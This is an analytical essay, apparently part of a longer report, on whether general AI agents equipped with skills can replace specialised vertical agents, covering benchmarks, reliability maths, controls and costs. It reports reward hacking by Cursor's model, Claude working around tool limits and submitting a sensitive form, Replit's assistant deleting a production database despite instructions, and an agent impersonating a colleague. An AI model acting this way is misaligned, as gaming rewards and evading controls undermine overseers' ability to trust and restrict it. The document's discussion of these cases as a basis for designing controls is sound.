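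## Can domain knowledge be supplied to a general agent?

Once someone writes it down, most of what specialists know is easier to supply to a general agent than a legal database is, because the database's owner can refuse to share it. In the largest controlled test, files of expert instructions raised general agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gains nearly disappeared when agents had to search for suitable instructions among thousands of public ones, and instructions that agents wrote for themselves without feedback didn't help. A few companies train the knowledge into a model instead and report modest gains in customer service and coding.

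### Four kinds of domain knowledge

A tool schema describes how to make a call but rarely when or why to make it. The freight agent's booking call was correct, but the agent was missing a rule about batteries. Domain knowledge of this sort comes in several kinds:

| Kind of knowledge | Freight example | How a general agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Lithium batteries need a dangerous-goods declaration | From its training or a web search |
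| Written private procedures | A manager must approve bookings above a set value | From the company's documents, if it has access |
| Unwritten practice | Staff avoid one terminal before public holidays | From past bookings, or from interviews that someone writes up |
| Judgement learned from outcomes | An experienced clerk can tell when a customer has misdescribed a cargo | From many past cases and their results |

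An agent may not use a fact it has access to. A model may have learned the battery rule but not apply it when filling in a form, and an agent won't look up an approval procedure unless it has a reason to check for one. Judgement is the hardest kind of knowledge to pass on in writing, because the clerk may not be able to say which details revealed what the cargo was.

### How a skill works

Skills are mainly a way to supply written procedures, along with any unwritten practice that somebody has taken the trouble to record. Anthropic launched them on 16 October 2025, as Willison (2025) reported in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, and made the format an open standard two months later. The freight company could put its battery rules in a folder like this:

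```
dangerous-goods/
├── SKILL.md
├── battery-sailings.md
└── check_declaration.py
```

`SKILL.md` starts with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions:

```
---
name: dangerous-goods
description: Use before booking batteries, paint, aerosols or other hazardous cargo.
---
1. Ask the customer for the safety data sheet.
2. Choose a sailing from battery-sailings.md.
3. Run check_declaration.py. Book only if nothing is missing.
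```

The agent takes in the folder in stages, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) calls progressive disclosure:

1. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill in the model's input.
2. A customer asks to ship batteries. If the model thinks the description fits, it reads the whole of `SKILL.md`.
3. The instructions mention `battery-sailings.md`, so the model opens that file too.
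4. The model runs `check_declaration.py` and reads the result. It doesn't need to read the code.

A skill's description takes about 50 tokens, its full instructions about 500, and a reference file 2,000 or more, according to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026). An agent with 300 skills would therefore start with about 15,000 tokens of descriptions. As with loading tool definitions on demand, the model has to judge from a line or two whether to read further. If the description said only "regulated cargo", the agent might book the batteries without opening the folder.

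A skill can also contain malicious instructions or code, so Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and checking every file in any skill from elsewhere.

### One agent with many skills

Barry Zhang and Mahesh Murag of Anthropic argue in *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead* (2025) that companies should stop building a separate agent for each field. An agent that can write and run code can already do most digital work. For example, it can produce a financial report without a harness designed for finance by fetching data from an API, saving it in files, analysing it in Python and writing up the results.

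Zhang and Murag say such an agent lacks expertise. They compare a mathematical genius who works out a tax return from first principles with an experienced tax professional. Most people would choose the professional, but they think today's agents are more like the genius. They propose a single general agent that uses MCP servers to connect to other systems and a library of skills to supply expertise. They liken models to processors, the software that runs the agent to an operating system, and skills to applications.

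Zhang and Murag say that people in finance, recruiting, accounting and law already write skills, and that large companies use them to explain their unusual internal software. They also mention Anthropic's own products for financial services and life sciences, but they give no measured gains for any of these. (Anthropic sells a general agent, so it benefits if companies accept the argument.)

The tax comparison also points to a limit of skills. A genius with a good handbook knows the procedures, but someone who has filed thousands of returns has also seen which returns the tax office questioned. Zhang accepts a limit of this kind, saying that skills hold procedural knowledge for particular tasks rather than everything an agent might need to remember.

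### Tests with and without skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test, with 87 tasks in eight domains, including finance, office work, natural science and software. Each task comes with skills that people wrote for that type of work, and a program checks the result. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, aiming for three attempts at each task with the skills and three without.

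Skills raised every combination's score by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Codex with GPT-5.5, for example, went from 46.8% to 66.5%. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 14.2 in finance, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that were rare in the models' training data, so they may be useful for teaching an agent an unusual business process. Compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7, so the freight company shouldn't just paste its whole manual into a folder.

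Skills lowered the average score on 13 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of these losses may be chance. But the transcripts showed ways that skills can do harm. Some prescribed a far heavier method than the task needed, some replaced a better method the model would have chosen by itself, and some led the agent to use a solver it couldn't debug.

The 16.6-point average gain is probably higher than a typical company would see. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which favours tasks that skills help with. They also required skills to cover a class of problems rather than contain answers, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, think many still give too much away. In one task, the agent has to find which days a set of river stations flooded. The three skills supplied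 explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting flood days, which leaves the agent little to work out.

Skills that people download from public collections do much worse. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public coding skills, each on ten requirements derived from the skill itself, and loaded the skill explicitly so the agent couldn't overlook it. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it. Four skills helped significantly and two hurt significantly, but even if none of the 98 had any effect, about five would reach the researchers' significance threshold by chance. A third of the paired runs passed every check both with and without the skill, which left no room for improvement. The models were also relatively cheap, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude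 Haiku 4.5.

The most helpful of these skills raised the score by 17.7 points. The project required a particular configuration library, but in half of the runs without the skill, agents never used it and wrote their own code instead. The models were capable of the work but lacked information about which method to use. The most harmful skill lowered the score by 17.0 points. In such cases, agents followed the skill's templates even where the task explicitly called for something else.

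A skill can also include software that the agent would otherwise lack. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on investment tasks and found that skills raised the mean score of eight models from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the agents with skills also got tested scripts and finance tools, including a portfolio optimiser. Skills raised scores on portfolio construction by 0.278 but made no difference on extracting standard figures from company filings, where every agent already had the query tool it needed. Much of the overall gain therefore probably came from the software rather than the instructions.

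### Finding the right skill

In most of these tests, a person had already chosen the relevant skills. Liu and colleagues removed that help step by step on 84 *SkillsBench* tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| Skills available | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, with loading left to the agent | 51.2% |
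| The task's own skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search of 34,000 skills, including the task's own | 40.1% |
| A search of 34,000 skills, without the task's own | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Even when only the task's own skills were installed, the agent loaded all of them in just 49% of its runs. A company that writes skills for its own work would probably get results closer to the second and third rows than to the fifth, which is more like downloading public skills and hoping that one fits. In the fifth row's condition, the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored slightly lower than they did with no skills.

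Agents can recover some of this loss. On a separate test of command-line work, Opus 4.6's score rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched for skills and rewrote them to suit the task. Newer models may also be better at choosing skills. Li and colleagues tested several later models and concluded that finding a skill usually isn't the main obstacle, although they counted a search as successful if the agent opened any of the task's skills. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a test comparing hand-picked skills with a full library on eleven current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but they haven't published results yet.

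A skill that helps one agent may hurt another, although its files load on any platform that supports the format and Anthropic says the skill should work there. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills with three models in three harnesses. On 37% of tasks, the skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some of those reversals may be chance, but in other cases the agent struggled to carry out the procedure the skill recommended. A company that changes its model therefore has to retest its skills, much as a vendor has to retest its harness.

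### Skills that agents write for themselves

A general agent can't write down a procedure it doesn't know, so someone has to supply that knowledge. When the agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their own skills before starting each task, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill was confidently wrong. In *FinSkillBench*, self-written skills added 0.005 to the mean score and increased token use by about 64%.

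Agents do much better when they can see how their attempts turned out. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had an agent write a skill, test it on tasks with automatic scoring, read the transcripts to find out what went wrong, and revise it. A separate reviewer rejected changes that did nothing or that the agent never used. The agent followed written instructions for all of this, and it had first improved those instructions by the same method. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, the success rates were:

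- 54.5% with SkillEvolver, an earlier method in which an agent revises a skill over two rounds
- 55.9% with the new method, but without improving the instructions first
- 56.4% with skills written by people
- 60.7% with the full method

(*SkillsBench* has changed its tasks between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so these figures are comparable with each other but not with the earlier ones.)

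This suggests that an agent can learn from outcomes and record the lessons as text, without changing the model. But the method needs a reliable score. If the freight company scored bookings by whether the server accepted them, the agent could write a skill that gets bookings accepted but leaves batteries undeclared.

### Putting knowledge in the model's weights

The alternative is to train the model on the field. In March 2023, the financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on about 700 billion tokens, just over half of them from financial documents, and it beat open models of similar size on financial tests. But larger general models, including GPT-4, soon did better on several of those tests without any special financial training. BloombergGPT shows the risk of paying for a whole new model to teach it facts,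 since general models kept improving and much of the financial knowledge was available to them too. People often cite it more broadly, as a warning against specialised models.

Recent specialised models start from a general one and learn mostly from use. Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, reported in March 2026 that its Apex 1.0 model resolved 73.1% of customer issues. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. A two-point lead matters when the agent handles two million conversations a week, but Intercom measured the lead itself, and newer general models have since come out.

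Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* also reports that a large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Fin had recently been using Sonnet 4.0 to write its answers, so part of the gain may have come from replacing an old model. The announcement attributes Apex's success to tests built from billions of data points about customer conversations, which a rival couldn't easily copy. More recently, Fin reported that another of its models, Apex for Procedures, produced 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5 on complex, multi-step requests. Sonnet 5 was the best frontier model Fin tested for this work, according to Fin, but it is not one of the strongest general models now available.

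Apex works from passages that other models in the system find in the customer's own documents, so it doesn't have to memorise each customer's policies. It either answers from those passages or passes the question to a person. Even this specialised agent therefore receives written knowledge as text, and training mainly improves its judgement about how to use it. Training also raises a privacy problem that a skill on the customer's own computers doesn't, because all customers share the knowledge in the model's weights. Fin removes identifying details from conversations before training on them and excludes some customers, such as those whose data it hosts in Europe or Australia.

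Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the coding company Cursor further trained the open model Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of data with a lot of code, then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, was trained the same way and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. That is a strong result for a specialised model.

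Cursor also trains on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' responses to the current model into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and releases the next version. In a comparison on live users, this made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Of these examples, this is the most like a clerk who learns from how past bookings turned out, and it fits Sutton's view much better than BloombergGPT does.

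But users' reactions are an imperfect measure of good work, and the model learned to exploit this. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A freight vendor that trained on customer satisfaction would need to watch for similar behavior, because a customer may be happy with a booking whose problems only appear when the container is inspected.

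General models also improve at specialised work without this kind of training. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Hebbia, which sells AI for financial research, measured a relative accuracy gain of about 20% on financial documents when it tried Claude Fable 5. This is a customer story on the model developer's website, so it is no more neutral than Intercom's announcement. Still, a vendor that spends a year on its own model has to expect general models to improve considerably in the meantime.

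### Is a skill a vertical agent in another form?

This evidence could mean that skills make separate agents unnecessary, since the same general agent could load the freight folder in the morning and a legal folder in the afternoon. It could also mean that the folder is itself the vertical agent, without its own user interface. Small skills fit the first interpretation better because they are just instructions, such as a 100-line guide to writing status reports. Large skills fit the second better because they are specialised software stored in a folder. Anthropic also describes a skill of more than 2,500 lines that coordinates three programs for analysing genetic data, and Zhang and Murag expect some skills to take weeks or months to build and maintain.

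Both interpretations lead to much the same answer about the model. Skills improved every combination in *SkillsBench* without any change to the weights, so a company doesn't need a specialised model to give an agent its written procedures. It is less clear whether judgement requires one. Fin and Cursor have huge numbers of interactions and a fairly quick signal of success, and their gains from training look real, if modest. A small legal vendor has far fewer interactions, and its advice is tested only years later. Even where outcomes are plentiful, nobody seems to have compared training on them with giving the newest general models a skill distilled from the same records, as in the method of Tao and colleagues.

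It is less clear whether skills can replace a vertical harness. They can do much of what it does, including setting the order of the steps and providing scripts that check the work. But the model decides whether to open a skill, and Opus 4.6 scored about four points higher when it was ordered to load the right ones. The freight company would still want a scripted check for a rule that must never be missed, such as the battery declaration, and that check would be a small piece of specialised harness inside a general agent.

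The specialised product could survive under either interpretation. Someone has to write the skills, test them with each new model and update them when the rules change, and many companies would rather pay a vendor to do that. But the vendor may find it hard to charge much for a folder of skills that customers can read and copy.

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes between skills that help a model do something it can't yet do reliably and skills that record how a particular team wants its work done. Which parts keep their value may depend on this distinction. The first kind may become unnecessary as models improve. The second should last longer, but that knowledge belongs to the customer. A vendor's more lasting advantage would then be what it has learned from many customers and hasn't written down where rivals can read it, such as which kinds of booking tend to go wrong.

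## Does the need for reliability favour specialised agents?

A vendor that knows which kinds of shipping booking tend to go wrong can write a check for each. These checks matter more when agents work unsupervised, because nobody will notice an undeclared battery before the ship sails. Narrow permissions, coded checks and repeated testing on one job make an agent more reliable, but a company can apply most of these to a general agent. The need for reliability is therefore a better argument for a specialised harness than for a specialised model.

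### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. If arranging a shipment takes 50 steps, from the first email to the last customs form, small differences in $p$ matter a lot:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{50} \approx 0.951$$

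The first agent fails on two shipments in five and the second on one in twenty. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the calculation around and asks how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a given level $s$. Under the same assumptions, the answer is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If mistakes at each step are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it can complete about 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it handle tasks ten times longer. General agents benefit from such improvements too, because a new model that makes a tenth as many mistakes leaves far fewer for a specialised agent's checks to catch.

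The formula treats every mistake as final, but the freight agent corrected its rejected date. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 95.1% of the 50-step tasks instead of 60.5%.

Errors may also cluster. In an extreme case, an agent might misread one request in a hundred and get every step of that task wrong, but do everything right on the other 99. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of tasks. Each failure is worse, though, because the misunderstanding affects all 50 steps and may keep the agent from noticing that anything is wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically derailed, and says researchers can't yet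 reliably predict what triggers the derailments.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a closer fit to the simple formula. In 10,664 runs, the success rate fell geometrically with the number of steps, and on the agentic task every model went from near-perfect to near zero within sixteen steps. If "near zero" means 5%, each step succeeded about 83% of the time. At that rate, an agent would complete only 2% of 20-step tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 completed over half of the tasks in Toolathlon, which take about 20 turns each. Steps and turns aren't quite the same, but mistakes were probably much harder to recover from in Mittal's task than in ordinary office software.

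An agent can only repair mistakes that it notices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, long before its effects were visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, since in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan or policy. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

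### Succeeding every time

A company that processes the same kind of booking every day needs an agent that gets it right every time. The usual measure of such reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a pass^8 of only 43% ($0.9^8 \approx 0.430$).

On a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of each task's own figure:

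$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ the success rate on task $t$. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can therefore score anywhere from 43% to 90% on pass^8. It gets 43% if it fails one attempt in ten on every task, and 90% if it always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth. The second agent is much easier to work with, because the company can give the tenth task to a person.

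The measure comes from the original τ-bench of 2024. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the earlier result that GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so even GPT-4o was consistent on some tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

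The best data on 2026 models come from Thinkingbox-Bench, which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built from 507 business tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for IT access. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and code checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had. The last column here follows from the other two:

| Model | Average success | Succeeded in all 20 attempts | Average success on the remaining tasks |
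|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on average success and by 30 points on consistency. It succeeded every time on nearly half of the tasks, so a company could give it that kind of work and leave the rest to staff. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it is hard to know which tasks to give it. Even 20 successes in a row don't prove that an agent can safely do a task unsupervised, because an agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

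The number of steps doesn't explain which business areas were hardest. Retail tasks needed 4.4 actions on average and car-insurance tasks 4.7, yet 14 models averaged 58.8% on retail and 33.2% on insurance. Hotel and travel bookings needed 8.8 actions, but the models did better on them than on insurance, averaging 39.6%. Li and colleagues suspect models are more familiar with standard retail work. The retail policy was also the shortest, at 945 words against 2,471 for insurance, so the models had fewer rules to follow. Either explanation would favour a specialist that knows the insurance rules well.

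In about 80% of failures, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. For Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share was over 96%. But Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when tools timed out or returned faulty replies, and were often more sensitive to rewordings of the request. These results are compatible. After a timeout, an agent usually only has to try again, but when a refund fails because the order hasn't shipped, it has to change its plan.

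Specialised training with reinforcement learning in the same sandbox raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success on these tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. A vendor that trains a small model for such work could therefore match some frontier models on average success. However, an average doesn't show whether the model became more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly despite large gains in accuracy. This is weaker evidence against general models than it seems, because their measure separates reliability from success. One component scores each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets the same 0.64 as one that succeeds 90% of the time, though the second would be far more useful to a freight company.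 Still, agents vary from one run to the next more than a single benchmark score suggests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

How much reliability matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

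### How a specialised agent gains reliability

A specialised agent is usually permitted fewer actions. A freight agent that can only search sailings, book containers and message customers can't delete the customer database, however badly it misunderstands a request. Restricting an agent's actions limits the damage from failures more than it reduces their number.

Fixed steps reduce the number of decisions the model has to make. If ordinary code handles 40 of the 50 steps in a shipment without error, the model handles only the other 10, and at 99% accuracy per step it completes 90.4% of shipments instead of 60.5%. But the fixed sequence has no step for a customer who wants to split a shipment between two ports, so the vendor has to add one or pass the request to a person.

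Code can also check what the model proposes, for example by comparing a container's weight with its limit. The rule then applies every time, as with Rodionov's scripted restarts.

A narrow purpose also reduces the testing an agent needs. If an agent handles 300 representative bookings without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). A vendor with one product can repeat that test whenever it changes the model, and can use the customer's own past bookings. The maker of a general agent with a hundred uses would need 30,000 cases for the same assurance about each use, and usually doesn't have the customer's records. But a freight company that uses the general agent for only three jobs needs 900 cases and can run them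 itself.

Selling an agent for one field doesn't guarantee that it will be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues list three well-known incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and OpenAI's Operator, a general agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The first two were products for a particular purpose. Three incidents can't show which kind of agent fails more often, and nobody seems to have published failure rates for both kinds in the same job. But the Replit case does show how an instruction differs from a permission, because the assistant couldn't have deleted the database if its login hadn't allowed deletion.

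### Adding the same controls to a general agent

None of these controls has to be part of a vertical agent. The freight company can give a general agent a login that permits only bookings, require a manager's approval above a set value, and put the dangerous-goods rule in the booking system itself:

```python
def check_booking(call):
    if call["cargo"] in DANGEROUS_GOODS and not call.get("declaration_id"):
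        return "Rejected: dangerous goods need a declaration."
```

This check applies to every agent and every clerk, and it keeps working when the company changes models. It is also better than a reminder in the prompt. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a long-running agent can lose safety rules from the start of the task when it condenses its history to save space, because those rules don't come up in the work until the agent breaks one.

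However, a check can only use the information it receives. The original `book_container` tool had no field for the cargo, so the company would have to add one, and the model would have to fill it in correctly. If a customer writes "power packs" and the model enters "electronics", the booking passes the check. An experienced vendor might have anticipated this and required the safety data sheet.

Permissions also fail to prevent many mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An ordinary login would have prevented the renaming, and a script could have stopped the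 waiting after a few turns, but the question would still have gone to the wrong person.

A more serious problem is that a capable agent may try to get around a control. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, reached data that required a token or a fee, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. This is related to the failure to refuse impossible tasks, but here the agent finds another route instead of making up an answer.

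Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The cases show that this can happen, but not how often it would happen in a freight office. They are still a reason for a company to be careful about where it puts its controls. If the battery check is only in the agent's booking tool, and the agent also has a web browser and a clerk's password, the agent could make a rejected booking through the website instead. Putting the check in the booking system would cover both routes.

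General agents are more exposed to this problem because they have more tools. An agent that can browse, run code and call any API has many ways to reach the same result, and a company can't easily list them all. A specialised agent with three tools has few alternatives, even if it runs on the same model. The company can get the same protection by giving a general agent only those three tools and a restricted login whenever it handles freight. This setup is a specialised harness, but the company doesn't need to buy it from a specialist.

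### Responsibility and approval for a stated use

Permissions don't determine who pays when a container ends up in the wrong port. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who relied on its website chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, although the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. A company that uses an agent should therefore expect to be liable to its customers for the agent's mistakes, whichever kind of agent it chose. Its contract may let it recover some of the loss from the supplier. A freight vendor can more easily promise a certain standard of booking, because it knows which tasks its agent will do and has tested it on them, whereas the maker of a general agent can't test every use its customers might find.

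In some fields the law requires a stated use. In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such a device, it reviews it for a particular intended use, so good results on general medical questions don't entitle a model's maker to sell it as a tool for finding tumours in scans. Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness can require another review, unless the FDA has agreed to a plan for them in advance. A hospital supplier therefore can't always switch to the newest model immediately, which weakens the argument that general models will overtake specialised products with each release. US law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations and lets them review the basis for each one, much as Rabanser and colleagues set a lower standard for assistants.

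The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires providers to test these systems against measures suited to their intended purpose. A company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties, so an employer that sets up a general agent to reject applicants might have to do the testing and documentation that a specialised vendor would have done.

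These laws regulate a product and its purpose, and they don't require a specialised model. The maker of a general agent could seek approval for one medical use, with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and evidence from the relevant patients. It would then be selling a specialised product built on its general agent, and would have to repeat the process for each new use.

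## When is a specialised agent worth its cost?

A specialised agent costs money to build, get approved and keep up to date. It recovers that money gradually, by succeeding more often than a general agent or by costing less to run, so it makes most sense for jobs that come up very often or where each success is worth a lot. Sales figures show that companies will pay for specialised products, at least in law, but they are poor evidence of which kind of agent does the work better.

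### The break-even rule

Suppose a company has $N$ tasks to hand over and each success is worth $V$. The vertical agent succeeds with probability $s_v$ and costs $c_v$ per task to run, while the general agent succeeds with probability $s_g$ and costs $c_g$. On average, a task is worth $V s_v - c_v$ with the vertical agent and $V s_g - c_g$ with the general one. If the vertical agent costs an extra $F$ to build and maintain, it pays for itself when

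$$N \times [V(s_v - s_g) + (c_g - c_v)] > F$$

As an invented example, say a correct booking is worth $20 to the freight company. The vertical agent succeeds 5 percentage points more often, costs $0.10 less per booking, and needs $220,000 for building and upkeep. Each booking then gains the company $1.00 from extra successes and $0.10 from cheaper running, so it breaks even at 200,000 bookings. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

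| Assumption changed | Gain per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | 200,000 |
| Success gap of 1 point | $0.30 | 733,000 |
| No success gap | $0.10 | 2,200,000 |
| Each failure also costs $80 to put right | $5.10 | 43,000 |
| Each success is worth $500 | $25.10 | 8,800 |

The fourth row adds the cost of fixing a failed booking, such as retrieving a container from the wrong port. The basic rule leaves this out and counts a failure only as a missed success. With this cost included, each prevented failure saves $100 instead of $20, so the same 5-point gap in reliability is worth five times as much.

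The rule also holds only if the gap lasts. At 100,000 bookings a year, the freight company would recover its $220,000 in two years. If a new general model cut the gap to 1 point after the first year, recovery would take more than four and a half years, and many more new models would have come out by then. A vendor that can move its agent onto each new model may keep more of its lead, but it has to pay for retesting.

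### Why rare tasks favour general agents

On each task, a specialist can gain at most the task's full value plus any saving in running costs. In the freight example that is $20.10, so a $220,000 specialist loses money below about 11,000 tasks, even if it always succeeds and the general agent always fails. If the company contests a port's late-collection charges only 300 times a year, it should use a general agent, a person or a cheaper kind of specialisation.

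A skill is one such option. If an employee can write and test one for $1,500, and it raises the general agent's success rate by 5 points without changing its running cost, the skill breaks even after 1,500 tasks. So a company might sensibly use skills to specialise its agent for dozens of fairly rare jobs without building or buying a separate agent for any of them.

A vendor can also pool tasks from many customers. Fifty freight companies with 4,000 bookings each make up the 200,000 that none of them has alone. Pooling works for jobs that are much the same everywhere, such as preparing a dangerous-goods declaration, but not for jobs on the many systems that only one company uses.

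General agents can write a specialised agent's control code and tests, which could also make it cheaper to build. If that cut the build cost from $220,000 to $22,000, break-even would fall to 20,000 bookings. Better general agents might then lead companies to build more specialised harnesses, at least for a while.

### Running costs

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

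Falling prices are a much bigger threat to vendors that compete on cost than to vendors that prevent failures. If both freight agents became 13 times cheaper to run, the specialised agent's saving of $0.10 per booking would shrink to less than a cent. With no other advantage, it would need 28.6 million bookings to break even instead of 2.2 million. If its success rate were also 1 point higher than the general agent's, break-even would rise from 733,000 to about 1.06 million bookings. With a 5-point lead, it would rise only from 200,000 to about 218,000.

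Companies' bills may not fall this way, because Epoch AI's estimate holds the score constant, while companies often use the savings to attempt harder work. In *下半年，垂直Agent先下牌桌？* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), an AI-application developer reports from experience that some long, complex agent tasks use a hundred or a thousand times as many tokens as a chat. A cheaper specialised model can save more money when a task costs several dollars.

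Bill McDermott, chief executive of the business-software company ServiceNow, argues that most business AI already runs on cheaper, domain-specific models, as Kahn reports in *ServiceNow finally might escape the 'SaaSpocalypse' with strong Q2 earnings beat* (2026). "We don't need Lamborghinis to deliver the mail," he said. This is a sales pitch, but it has some experimental support. Specialised training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score slightly above GPT-6 Astra's on the business tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench.

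However, a company can save money without training a model. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it well. A general agent could do the same, but its maker would have to know which model is good enough for each of a much wider range of tasks.

The harness can change the running cost as much as the model does. The narrower of the two OpenHands agents fixed front-end bugs about as well as the general one for $1.19 less per task. That saving would repay $220,000 in about 185,000 tasks, even with no difference in success. But specialisation can also make an agent more expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took three times as many actions with Parthenon's legal layer as without it. If a freight specialist succeeded 1 point more often but cost $0.25 more per booking, the company would lose 5 cents on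 every booking, however many it handled.

### OpenAI's Presence

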